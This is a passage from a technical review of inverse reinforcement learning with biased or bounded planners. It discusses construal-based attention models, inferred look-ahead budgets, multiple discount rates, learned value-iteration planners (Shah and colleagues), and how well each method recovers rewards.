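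The group's earlier paper, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), also learns an internal model and a reward function by maximum likelihood, for tasks with discrete choices. It also looks for the inferred beliefs in neural activity, which could provide a check that behaviour alone cannot. The subject was again artificial. Pitkow, one of the group, said in a talk that they trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and recovered the network properties that implemented them.

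### Leaving things out of the plan

A person's world model can also be wrong because it is incomplete. A driver overtaking on a motorway has to think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can safely ignore one parked on the verge. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models a driver who picks some of the objects in a scene and plans as if the others didn't exist. The researchers call the chosen set a *construal*. They score a construal $C$ in a state $s$ by

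$$\mathrm{VOR}(s,C) = V(s,\pi_C) - |C|,$$

where $\pi_C$ is the best policy for a world containing only the objects in $C$, $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the reward that this policy earns in the real scene, and $|C|$ is the number of objects. A good construal is therefore small but still leads to good driving. The driver chooses one with probability

$$P(C|s) \propto e^{\mathrm{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(s,C)}.$$

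Each $\phi_i$ counts the objects of one kind in $C$, such as ice patches, and the weight $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind of object or, if negative, towards ignoring it. With $\lambda_{\text{ice}} = -10$, noticing an ice patch carries a penalty of 11 (1 for the extra object and 10 for the bias), so the driver tends to notice it only if doing so improves the expected reward by more than 11.

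The test world is a small road grid. Reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. In one scene, the driver with a weight of −10 crosses the first ice patch and avoids the second. The driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

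The observer knows the rewards and wants the weights. It can't see which construal the driver picked, so it adds up the probability of the trip over all of them:

$$P(\text{trip}|\lambda) = \sum_C P(C|s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t|s_t).$$

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, each with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the observer 125 trips per driver across 25 scenes. The observer recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weight for parked cars much less accurately.

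A bias about parked cars is harder to see than a bias about cones because hitting a car carries a much larger penalty. The driver loses 100 and also forfeits the 100 for reaching the goal, so it has good reason to notice a parked car in its way, whatever its bias. If the car is well out of the way, the bias may determine whether the driver notices it, but the driving looks the same in both cases. Hitting a cone is a small enough loss for the bias to affect how the driver behaves. This is a problem for using the method for safety, since the most dangerous biases may be the ones that ordinary driving reveals least.

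In one scene, standard IRL couldn't explain such a driver by adjusting the reward instead. The simulated driver had a weight of −10 for ice and 10 for cones, and it used two ice patches between cones about equally often. The IRL model was given the true rewards and could fit an added reward for driving on ice between cones, two kinds of noise and the discount rate. Its best fit was much noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes didn't reach the goal. It used the first patch but largely avoided the second, and it assigned a substantially lower probability to the recorded trips than the attention model did.

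This is probably because a bonus can attract a driver to ice, but the driver will still plan for the ice being slippery. The real driver had left the ice out of its plan and treated both patches as ordinary road. A completely unrestricted reward could still match the driving in this one scene, as in Rawat and Rust's example. The researchers picked the scene to show that IRL can fail, so it doesn't show how often it does.

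The method also worked in a realistic driving simulator, using ten scenes from recorded traffic. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers let the driver notice only one other vehicle at a time, which leaves 15 construals in a scene with 15 vehicles instead of more than 32,000. The biases concerned the direction and movement of the other vehicles. About 12 minutes of driving from each of the 215 simulated drivers was enough to recover the weights reliably. The other vehicles followed recorded human trajectories, but the biased drivers were all simulated, so the result doesn't show that the model describes how people pay attention.

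The observer knew the reward in all these recovery tests, so they covered only half of a joint fit. Inferring the reward as well would bring back the problem from the frozen pond. A driver who keeps clipping cones may not notice them, or may notice them and not care, and an observer who also has to infer the penalty for hitting a cone can explain the same driving by either poor awareness of the cones or a low penalty.

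## How is a limited look-ahead inferred together with the reward?

Some people know the whole map but plan only a short way ahead, like the walker who looks three steps ahead and turns left for the café. A driver who overlooks a patch of ice has a different limitation, an incomplete model of the road. To infer what a person with a short look-ahead values, an observer has to decide how to represent the look-ahead, then estimate both its length and the reward from the person's choices.

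### Three ways to be short-sighted

The walker is two steps from a café worth 4 and five steps from a restaurant worth 10. Because the walker has a *cut-off depth* of $h = 3$ steps, they would turn left even if the restaurant were worth 1,000.

A *steeper discount* can produce the same turn. If a reward $d$ steps away shrinks to $\gamma^d$ of its value, the café is worth $4\gamma^2$ and the restaurant $10\gamma^5$, so a walker who makes no random slips turns left whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.74. This walker still takes the restaurant into account, and would turn right for one worth 1,000 unless $\gamma$ were below 0.16. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount can imitate a cut-off exactly, because a discount leaves some weight on every later step, including those beyond $h$ that a cut-off excludes. A discount steep enough to make the restaurant negligible would also shrink the café's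 value. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the restaurant keeps 0.2 per cent of its value and the café only 9 per cent.

The third representation is a *limit on computation*. Suppose the walker can consider ten places, starting with the nearest. On a plain street that covers five steps in each direction, so the walker finds the restaurant and turns right. If every corner instead opens onto two new streets, there are two places one step away, four two steps away and eight three steps away, so the walker reaches the limit during the third step. How far the walker looks ahead therefore depends on the layout of the streets, even though the walker's values stay the same.

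Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) argue against Boltzmann models with an example in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In one maze, where an orange star and a blue star are both easy to find, an agent prefers the orange one. In another, where the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model bases each choice on the true value of the options, so it must predict the same choice in both mazes.

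### Setting the limit in advance

The simplest approach is to choose a limit rather than infer it. For route choice in Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used IRL with a *receding horizon* of ten steps, a planning window that moves forward with the traveller. Kim and colleagues report that it predicted routes at least as well as an infinite horizon. All the demonstrations shared one horizon, so the result doesn't show how far ahead any particular traveller looks. Because it concerns only the predicted routes, it also doesn't show whether the learned reward came closer to what travellers care about.

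Modelling limited search also helps an observer explain failed plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that searches for part of a plan, carries it out, and then searches again. Suppose the walker follows a lane towards the restaurant, meets a dead end and comes back. A perfect planner who knew the map and wanted the restaurant would never have entered the lane, so an observer that assumes perfect planning has to treat the detour as noise or look for another goal. An observer that allows for limited search can explain the detour as an oversight on the way to the restaurant. Inferring a goal is easier than inferring a whole reward function, though, since the observer only has to choose among candidate goals.

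*Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses a limited planner to help robots learn from one to three demonstrations. It infers a short program describing what the person was trying to do, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size, and scores each candidate program by how rational the demonstration would be if that program were correct. The planner's finite computing budget is a setting, not an estimate of the demonstrator's limits. After one demonstration, robots using this inference succeeded in new scenes 34 percentage points more often than systems without it, and after three the gap was 28 points. Success in new scenes tests the inferred aim better than a prediction score does, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling limited planning because the other systems left out the whole inference step.

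### A budget that the observer cannot see

Jacob and colleagues infer the limit itself. They assume that several people may share a reward but differ in how much computation they can do. At each step, person $i$ draws a budget $b$ from a personal distribution $p(b \mid \eta_i)$, then plans with that budget. The observer can't see $b$, so it adds up the probability of the action over every possible budget:

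$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b \mid \eta_i)\, \pi(a \mid s; R_\theta, b).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the reward function and $\eta_i$ for those of the person's budget distribution. The observer adjusts both to make all the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Suppose a walker looks three steps ahead on 60 per cent of walks and five steps ahead on the others. With the restaurant worth 10, the walker turns left 59 per cent of the time. An observer that assumes full look-ahead concludes that the restaurant is worth about 3.6, slightly less than the café. An observer that allows for a hidden look-ahead budget can explain the same 59 per cent with the true values, but also with a restaurant worth 6 and a three-step look-ahead on 55 per cent of walks.

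Suppose the observer also sees the walker choose when the restaurant is only three steps away. Both budgets reach that far, so the budget doesn't affect the choice. The walker turns left 0.25 per cent of the time if the restaurant is worth 10, and 12 per cent of the time if it is worth 6. The observer can infer the restaurant's value from this frequency, then return to the longer street and infer the budget. This relies on the restaurant being worth the same in both places and on the demonstrator facing choices at different distances, which a single street doesn't provide.

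Computing the sum over budgets directly would require the observer to rerun the planner for each budget every time it adjusts the reward. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer in stages and can stop at any stage with a usable one. For example, a search that looks ahead 20 steps has already looked ahead 19 steps, 18 steps, and so on. If each stage takes one unit of work, planning separately for every budget from 1 to 20 takes 210 units, while a single run that saves its answer after each stage takes 20. This requires that each stage can build on the previous one with little extra computation, as is the case when searching through a maze, reasoning about what a listener will understand, or exploring a tree of chess moves.

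### What the budgets predicted

In the maze test, Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. To account for what lay beyond its limit, an agent estimated the value of places at the edge of its search with a rough rule, an average of the exits' rewards that gave nearer exits more weight and ignored the walls. The observer knew this rule and had to infer the rewards and the look-ahead limits.

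| Model | Next moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 5% |
| Fixed look-ahead of 20 | 16% |
| Boltzmann, fitted noise level | 20% |
| Inferred budgets | 44% |

The gap is large, but all three rivals did worse than random guessing among the four directions, which would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The observer also used the same planner that produced the behaviour, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

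The observer recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted noise level of the Boltzmann model was about the same for all five agents. From this, Jacob and colleagues infer that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from errors in the exits' rewards. Some of these errors may instead come from the agents' own randomness, since they chose their moves by a Boltzmann rule. If the researchers are right, the observer learned the planning limitation well and the reward less well. They compared the inferred budgets with the true ones but did not do the same for the rewards, so the 44 per cent measures prediction and is only indirect evidence about the rewards the observer learned.

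Their second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if a listener who heard "purple" would probably pick one of the others. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning about the other player, and they learn it together with the meanings of the words. Both players want the listener to pick the right patch, so there's no hidden reward to recover.

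The budgets hardly affected accuracy. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model with inferred budgets identified the speaker's colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 for a model with a fitted noise level. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it scored 82.7, below both the noise model (83.5) and a model that took every description literally (83.3). The inferred budgets were easier to interpret than the noise levels. The weakest players were fitted with no reasoning about the listener and stronger players with a mixture, while the fit by difficulty included such reasoning only in the hardest rounds. The budgets describe the players reasonably, but the accuracy scores give little reason to prefer them to noise levels.

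In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines before moving. Imitation alone predicted human moves with 42.06 per cent accuracy. Adding a search of 100 positions for every player raised this to 43.64 per cent. With players grouped by rating, fitting a parameter that controls how widely the search explores gave 43.77 per cent, and fitting budgets instead gave 44.17 per cent. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

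Jacob and colleagues learned how to evaluate chess positions from 6 million moves before fitting any budgets, so this test didn't infer the reward and the budget together. They also used the same evaluation for every player. A strong player who examines few positions but judges them well might therefore appear to search more than they do.

### One reward, several discounts

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) represents short-sightedness as a discount and uses demonstrations from several experts who share a reward but discount it differently. In its medical example, taking patients off a ventilator, a more aggressive doctor may give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's state.

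Observing experts with different discounts can reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Potential-shaping bonuses cancel out at only one discount, so the behaviour of a second expert with a different discount can rule them out. Earlier theory showed that two such experts can determine the reward up to a constant under Boltzmann-style choice if the observer knows both discounts. Yao and colleagues study the case where the observer doesn't know them.

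Suppose two walkers have the same reward function and differ only in patience, and one always turns left while the other always turns right. The left-turner's discount satisfies $\gamma_1^3 R < 4$, where $R$ is the value of the restaurant, and the right-turner's satisfies $\gamma_2^3 R > 4$. The right-turner must therefore be more patient. Since no discount exceeds 1, the restaurant must also be worth more than 4, which could not be inferred from the left-turner's behaviour alone. The exact values of the restaurant and the discounts remain undetermined. If the restaurant is worth 10, the left-turner's discount is below about 0.74 and the right-turner's is above it, while if the restaurant is worth 5, the threshold is about 0.93.

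All of this assumes that the experts share a reward function. If the left-turner prefers the café, the observer will mistake a difference in reward for a difference in patience. Yao and colleagues leave experts who differ in both to later work.

Two obvious ways of fitting the discounts fail:

- One extends Ng and Russell's original method, which looks for a reward that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. With unknown discounts, it sometimes assigns the same discount to experts who behave differently. The shared reward then can't explain why they differ, except by making their different actions equally good.
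- The other maximises the likelihood of the behaviour, counting later actions less according to the discount. But the fit is choosing that discount, so it can improve its score by changing how much the actions count. Yao and colleagues prove that a solution that reproduces every expert exactly may not have the best score.

They therefore use an outer search to propose a discount for each expert and an inner search to find the best reward for those discounts. One version of the method requires the experts' policies to be distinguishable from each other, and the other requires the reward to reproduce how often each expert visits different states. Trying every combination of three discounts in steps of 0.01 takes about a million inner searches. An outer search that uses earlier results to choose which discounts to try next took about 100 or fewer on their smallest problem.

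They also checked how much ambiguity remains. Each additional expert adds one equation for every action in every state but only one new unknown per state, so more experts should leave fewer solutions. In three small simulated worlds with three experts each, a reward could reproduce all the behaviour only under the true discounts. With two experts in the smallest world, they found such a reward for every pair of discounts they tried, and about 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks. All the rewards matched both experts perfectly, so predicting behaviour in the original world could not have identified the bad ones.

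The algorithms recovered the order of the discounts but not their values. On the smallest world, one of them estimated discounts of roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. The learned rewards still transferred well, with an average error of about 0.04 or less in five of the six combinations of algorithm and world and 0.21 in the sixth. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the reward itself as well as the predictions. However, the experts were simulated and had exactly the shared reward and steady discounting that the algorithms assume. The theory also assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. The second algorithm matches the experts' behaviour only to within a tolerance, so it admits more solutions than the theory allows.

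### A look-ahead that varies with the situation

People may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim and colleagues studied this with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway, and fitted a separate model to each person.

The starting point is *adversarial IRL*, in which one network learns to distinguish the participant's actions from those of a simulated policy, and the reward function is part of that network. The policy trains on the reward, then the network trains against the updated policy, repeating until the simulated actions are hard to distinguish from the participant's. The standard version assumes unlimited look-ahead.

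Kim and colleagues instead trained four policies on a single shared reward, one for each planning depth. The depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for the highway. The policy for depth $h$ adds up the rewards over $h$ steps and uses a learned estimate, its *critic*, for everything later. A final network, the *router*, gives each depth a weight that depends on the current state:

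$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s).$$

This is the same kind of sum that Jacob and colleagues use, except that the weights can change from state to state.

Depth has a weaker meaning here than for the walker, because the critic covers everything beyond the window, so a policy with a depth of two can still respond to a distant reward. Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were perfect, depth would not affect how to evaluate the policy's actions. Depth matters only because the critics are imperfect. It determines how much a policy relies on summed rewards and how much on the critic's estimate. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

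On episodes withheld from training, the new model predicted people's actions better than the standard method did:

| Model | Road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, unlimited look-ahead | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixed depths, same weights throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixed depths, weights vary by state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

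Plain imitation predicted actions even better, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its being trained directly to predict them. In the highway data, participants did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the withheld steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would have matched plain imitation and beaten every model that learned a reward.

Much of the improvement doesn't depend on knowing when people look further ahead. In one highway run, weighting the four policies equally everywhere reached 0.688, against 0.624 for the standard method and 0.720 for the full model, so the fixed mixture accounted for two thirds of the gain. Some of this might come from averaging alone, which often improves predictions. Comparing it with a mixture of four policies of the same depth would show how much.

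The model also came closer to people's failure rate. Participants crossed the road successfully in 52 per cent of the withheld episodes. Simulated pedestrians succeeded about 60 per cent of the time under the new model, about 79 per cent under the standard method and about 38 per cent under plain imitation.

### Is the inferred depth a stable trait?

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each person's inferred depth changes near a vehicle. On the road, these changes correlated at 0.75 between two training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On the highway, repeatability between runs was only 0.17 to 0.28. Averaging three runs helps, but the highway measure is still too unstable to describe an individual driver with confidence.

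The averaged depths were related to some questionnaire scores. More anxious pedestrians had inferred depths that varied less ($r = -0.295$), but this relation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for game score. In one run, it also disappeared when the researchers stopped fitting the router as soon as its predictions on withheld data stopped improving. More impulsive drivers had larger changes in depth near other cars ($r = 0.42$ after controlling for game score). This is the strongest questionnaire result, but it depends on the highway measure that varied so much between runs. A connection to personality would make it more plausible that the depths reflect something about people, but these results are too fragile to establish one.

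### Better predictions from nearly the same reward

Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so Kim and colleagues compared the reward learned by the new model with the one learned by the standard method. The two correlated at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of the same method from different random starting points correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 on the road and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway. Changing the planning assumptions therefore affected the reward only slightly more than changing the starting point on the road, and no more on the highway, so the new model's better predictions came mainly from its planner.

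This might mean that the standard method's reward was already about right and that assuming unlimited look-ahead did little harm. But the two methods could also make the same mistakes, since they use the same kind of reward network and training procedure. Their agreement can't show which explanation is correct, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to have recovered a true reward or one that would carry over to a different environment.

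The design also allows a reward that contains nothing beyond the behaviour. If the simulated policy matched the participant perfectly, the network could do no better than give even odds on every action, and in this model that happens only when

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This is the reward in Rawat and Rust's example, which reproduces behaviour without any need to plan ahead. The fitted rewards did not go that far. Kim and colleagues divided the road task into ten kinds of situation, according to the pedestrian's position and how close the cars were. The learned reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they moved forward in six, so it does not simply record what people did most often.

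But when training the policies, Kim and colleagues added fixed rewards to the learned one at the end of each episode, including a bonus for crossing and a penalty for collisions. They did this for both their own model and the standard one. The simulated pedestrians may have waited partly because of that penalty, so the learned reward alone might understate how much participants cared about not being hit.

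Finally, Kim and colleagues trained the reported model in two stages rather than all at once. They first trained the reward and the four policies with equal weights on every depth, then froze them and trained the router. When they trained everything together on the road task, two versions of the router predicted 72.6 and 71.9 per cent of actions, against 76.8 and 76.7 per cent with separate training. These figures come from the same episodes the models trained on, and the researchers didn't tune the joint version separately. They suggest that when the router and the policies change at the same time, shifts in the depth weights alter the signal each policy learns from.

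Separate training gave better predictions, but the inferred depths had no effect on the reward. If someone looks only two steps ahead near a car and ten steps ahead on an empty road, the reward is still learned in a stage that gives both depths the same weight in both places.

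## Can the planner itself be learned as a neural network?

The methods described so far each begin with a short list of possible limitations, such as a steep discount, a false belief or a short look-ahead. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network as the whole planner $D$, hoping that the demonstrator's regular mistakes would end up in the network's weights and not in the inferred reward. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that writing down every human bias by hand had looked hard, so he wanted to see what happens if you "throw deep learning at the problem".

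### A network that plans

An ordinary network would have to learn to plan from scratch. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) instead builds planning into the network's structure. The design is based on *value iteration*, the textbook method for solving the Bellman equation. On a map divided into squares, value iteration starts every square's value at zero, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the rewards and the values of the squares one move away until the values settle.

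On a grid, each recalculation uses only neighbouring squares and follows the same rule everywhere. A convolutional network, the kind used to recognise images, does the same thing when it slides a small filter of weights across a picture. One round of planning then becomes one layer:

$$Q^{(k)}_a(s) = \sum_{\delta}\big(W^{r}_{a,\delta}\,r(s+\delta) + W^{V}_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}(s+\delta)\big), \qquad V^{(k)}(s) = \max_a Q^{(k)}_a(s).$$

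Here $\delta$ runs over a square and its neighbours, and $W^r$ and $W^V$ are the filters for action $a$. Suppose a step to the right succeeds 80 per cent of the time and slips up or down 10 per cent of the time each, and the discount is 0.95. A perfect planner's $W^V$ for "right" then has a weight of 0.76 on the right-hand neighbour and 0.095 on each of the squares above and below. An overconfident planner who expects to slip only 4 per cent of the time in total would have weights of 0.912 and 0.019. Gradient descent can move the filters from one setting to the other, so the weights can learn a bias.

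Tamar and colleagues trained value iteration networks to imitate shortest paths on random maps and tested them on new ones. On 28-by-28 grids, they reached the goal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. On 8-by-8 grids, the two kinds of network performed almost equally well.

The design limits which biases the network can express. It uses the same filters in every round, so it shrinks future rewards by the same factor at each step. A hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$ halves a reward's value over the first step of delay but reduces it by only 9 per cent between the ninth and the tenth, so the network can only approximate this discounting. Shah told Filan that his networks probably couldn't compute the simulated biases exactly but would get very close.

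Shah and colleagues also used only ten rounds of planning on 14-by-14 grids. Each round carries information one square further, so a reward much more than ten steps away can't influence the network's plan. Tamar and colleagues used 20 rounds on 16-by-16 maps in one of their experiments. Shah said in the interview that his horizon was probably too short to express perfect planning. When the network was learning badly, he worked out by hand which weights would produce an optimal policy and found that his architecture couldn't represent them. He fixed this by adding a layer to the part that processes the reward, and the trained network also improved a lot.

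### Fitting the planner, the reward, or both

Write the network as $f_\theta(w, r)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given many maps $W$, their rewards $R$ and the demonstrator's policies $\Pi$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how improbable the network makes the demonstrator's actions. Because the whole network is differentiable, gradient descent can reduce the loss by changing different things:

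$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(W,R),\Pi\big), \qquad \min_{R}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(W,R),\Pi\big), \qquad \min_{\theta,R}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(W,R),\Pi\big).$$

The left-hand problem is to train the planner on known rewards. The middle one is to freeze the planner and search for input rewards that would have led it to behave as the demonstrator did. The right-hand one is to fit the planner and the rewards jointly.

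Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behavior alone can't determine both the planner and the reward, so a joint fit needs further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all sufficiently similar maps, so a single network has to explain thousands of policies. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases for different tasks. It is also hard to make precise, because a lookup table with a separate policy for every map is technically one planner. Shah told Filan that the method relies on neural networks tending to learn simple functions instead.

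The mirror image, in which the demonstrator seeks the lowest reward, survives this assumption. Each of the two algorithms excludes it differently.

**Known rewards.** The observer knows what the demonstrator wanted on some of the maps. It trains the planner on those, freezes it, and infers the rewards on the rest. (Shah and colleagues call this Algorithm 1.)

**Optimal start (Algorithm 2).** The observer knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It generates maps and rewards, computes optimal policies for them, and trains the planner network to imitate those policies. It then uses this planner to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, and adjusts the planner and rewards together. Without the optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

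Shah considered the known-rewards setting unrealistic in practice but useful for building intuition. Filan was a little more hopeful about it and described how some economists pay participants in lottery tickets. If people prefer a ticket to nothing, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. Until someone wins, the experimenter therefore knows the scale of the reward.

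Filan also questioned starting from an optimal planner. In the final stage, only this starting point keeps the planner near optimality, so the strength of the near-optimality assumption depends on the step size and the length of training. He suggested penalising the weights for moving away from the optimal planner's. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said that starting from optimality was just the first approach he had thought of.

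### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The experiment used random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Six of the twelve demonstrators chose the action that looked best to them. They were an optimal agent, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic agent with a short horizon, and overconfident and underconfident agents that misjudged how reliable their moves were. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added.

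The observer received 8,000 demonstrations for each demonstrator. Each demonstration was a complete policy, with a choice for every open square. At least half the squares on each map were open, so each demonstrator's policies contained more than 780,000 choices. The known-rewards method used 7,000 of the maps to learn the planner and inferred rewards on the other 1,000. The optimal-start method inferred rewards on all 8,000, after training on 7,000 simulated maps. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

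For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either perfect or Boltzmann planning, froze it, and inferred the rewards. Because every method used this kind of network, any difference came from the assumption about the demonstrator and not from the network's inaccuracy. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred reward and measuring how much *true* reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column replaces the network with nearly exact value iteration for an optimal demonstrator.

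| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Known rewards | Optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
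| Noisy optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy Naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy Sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **79.7** | **89.5** | **86.4** | **71.9** |

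### Where the gain came from

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But most of the advantage is largely unrelated to the biases they simulated.

For the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality averages 86.6 per cent and the learning methods average 86.6 and 87.0, so learning the planner gained essentially nothing. For the six noisy ones, assuming optimality averages only 47.4, while assuming Boltzmann choice averages 84.8. An observer that knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose between these two assumptions accordingly, would average 85.7 over all twelve. The optimal-start method averages 86.4, so its benefit came mostly from learning how noisy the demonstrator was. That is useful because a real observer wouldn't know this in advance, but fitting a single noise level takes less computation and might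 have done nearly as well.

The known-rewards method gains more, and all of the extra gain comes from two demonstrators, the noisy Naive and noisy Sophisticated discounters. It scores 98.5 and 98.8 per cent on these, more than 20 points above the better fixed assumption. On the other ten demonstrators it averages 87.7 per cent, against 87.6 for the observer that picks the right fixed assumption. The results on the two noisy discounters are the best evidence in the study that a network can learn a bias nobody described to it.

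Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did, because they give the planner ground truth to learn from. The known-rewards method does worse than the other method with both overconfident demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that the other method benefits from training on optimal behaviour, since most of the simulated people were close to optimal.

Methods that inferred better rewards did not predict actions better, either. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the four network methods in the table correctly predicted between 53 and 64 per cent of the demonstrators' actions. The exact planner, which had recovered the most reward from noise-free behaviour, predicted 20 to 26 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five possible actions.

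### Was the benefit "dwarfed"?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. Their evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, from whom the exact planner recovers 98.1 per cent of the reward. Their text reports 86.9 per cent for the known-rewards method and 86.2 per cent for the optimal-start method. In their full table, however, 86.2 is the figure for a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. The optimal-start method they describe trains both at once and recovers 88.5 per cent. With either figure, the gap from the exact planner is about ten points.

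The full table supports the conclusion for demonstrators without noise. For these demonstrators, the exact planner averages 95.8 per cent, with scores from 87.5 to 98.9. That average is about nine points higher than any network's, and learning the planner gives no improvement.

The exact planner does worse on the noisy demonstrators, averaging 48.1 per cent and falling below 9 per cent on two of them. This brings its overall average down to 71.9 per cent, lower than that of either learning method. It fails on the same demonstrators as the network that assumes optimality, which suggests that the assumption causes the failures and that exact planning does not make up for it.

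On noisy behaviour, the natural comparison for the learning methods would be an exact planner that expects Boltzmann noise, but Shah and colleagues report no such test. Shah told Filan that he would expect such a planner to beat the network version. If being exact added the same nine points, the exact planner would reach about 94 per cent on the noisy demonstrators, slightly above the known-rewards method's 92.5. So the claim may well hold for noisy demonstrators too, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish it.

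The exact planner allowed for no bias, yet it recovered 96 to 99 per cent of the reward from the noise-free Naive, Sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident demonstrators. On this benchmark, those biases left little for a learned planner to improve. The likely reason, which Shah gave Filan, is that the score depends mostly on finding the single best square. A discounter who gives in to a small reward nearby still heads for the best square from many other places, and the observer sees the choice at every one of them. The exception is the myopic demonstrator, who resembles the walker that never considers the restaurant. There, even the exact planner loses 12 points. A benchmark made up of demonstrators like that would better test whether learning a bias is worthwhile.

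Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. They expected the case for learning to grow stronger as differentiable planners improved.

### Deeper planners since 2019

Neural planners have improved since the original value iteration networks. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that a value iteration network trained in the original way often got trapped at a local peak of its own value function and stopped moving. This matters for inferring rewards because a demonstrator who settles for a nearby reward would behave in much the same way. If the network has such failures, they may be mistaken for the demonstrator's, or the inferred reward may be distorted to compensate for them.

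Depth was the other weakness. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) added connections that skip over layers, along with two other components, which let them train networks with hundreds of layers. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) attributed the trouble with long routes to too few layers and an overly simple world model inside the network. Their redesigned network has 5,000 layers and can find its way through 100-by-100 mazes, which typically take thousands of planning steps. Learned planners can now run for far more than the ten rounds used in the 2019 experiment.

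Both teams wanted networks that plan well, but an observer needs more than that. A deeper network should recover some of the nine points lost to approximation. But it can also represent more planners, including more of the useless ones that reproduce behaviour from any reward, so the assumptions would have to exclude more of them.

### Skipping the planner

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) challenges the 2019 method more directly by raising the possibility that the observer doesn't need to learn a planner at all. Like the known-rewards method, it starts with a collection of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, but it trains a network to predict the reward straight from the behaviour.

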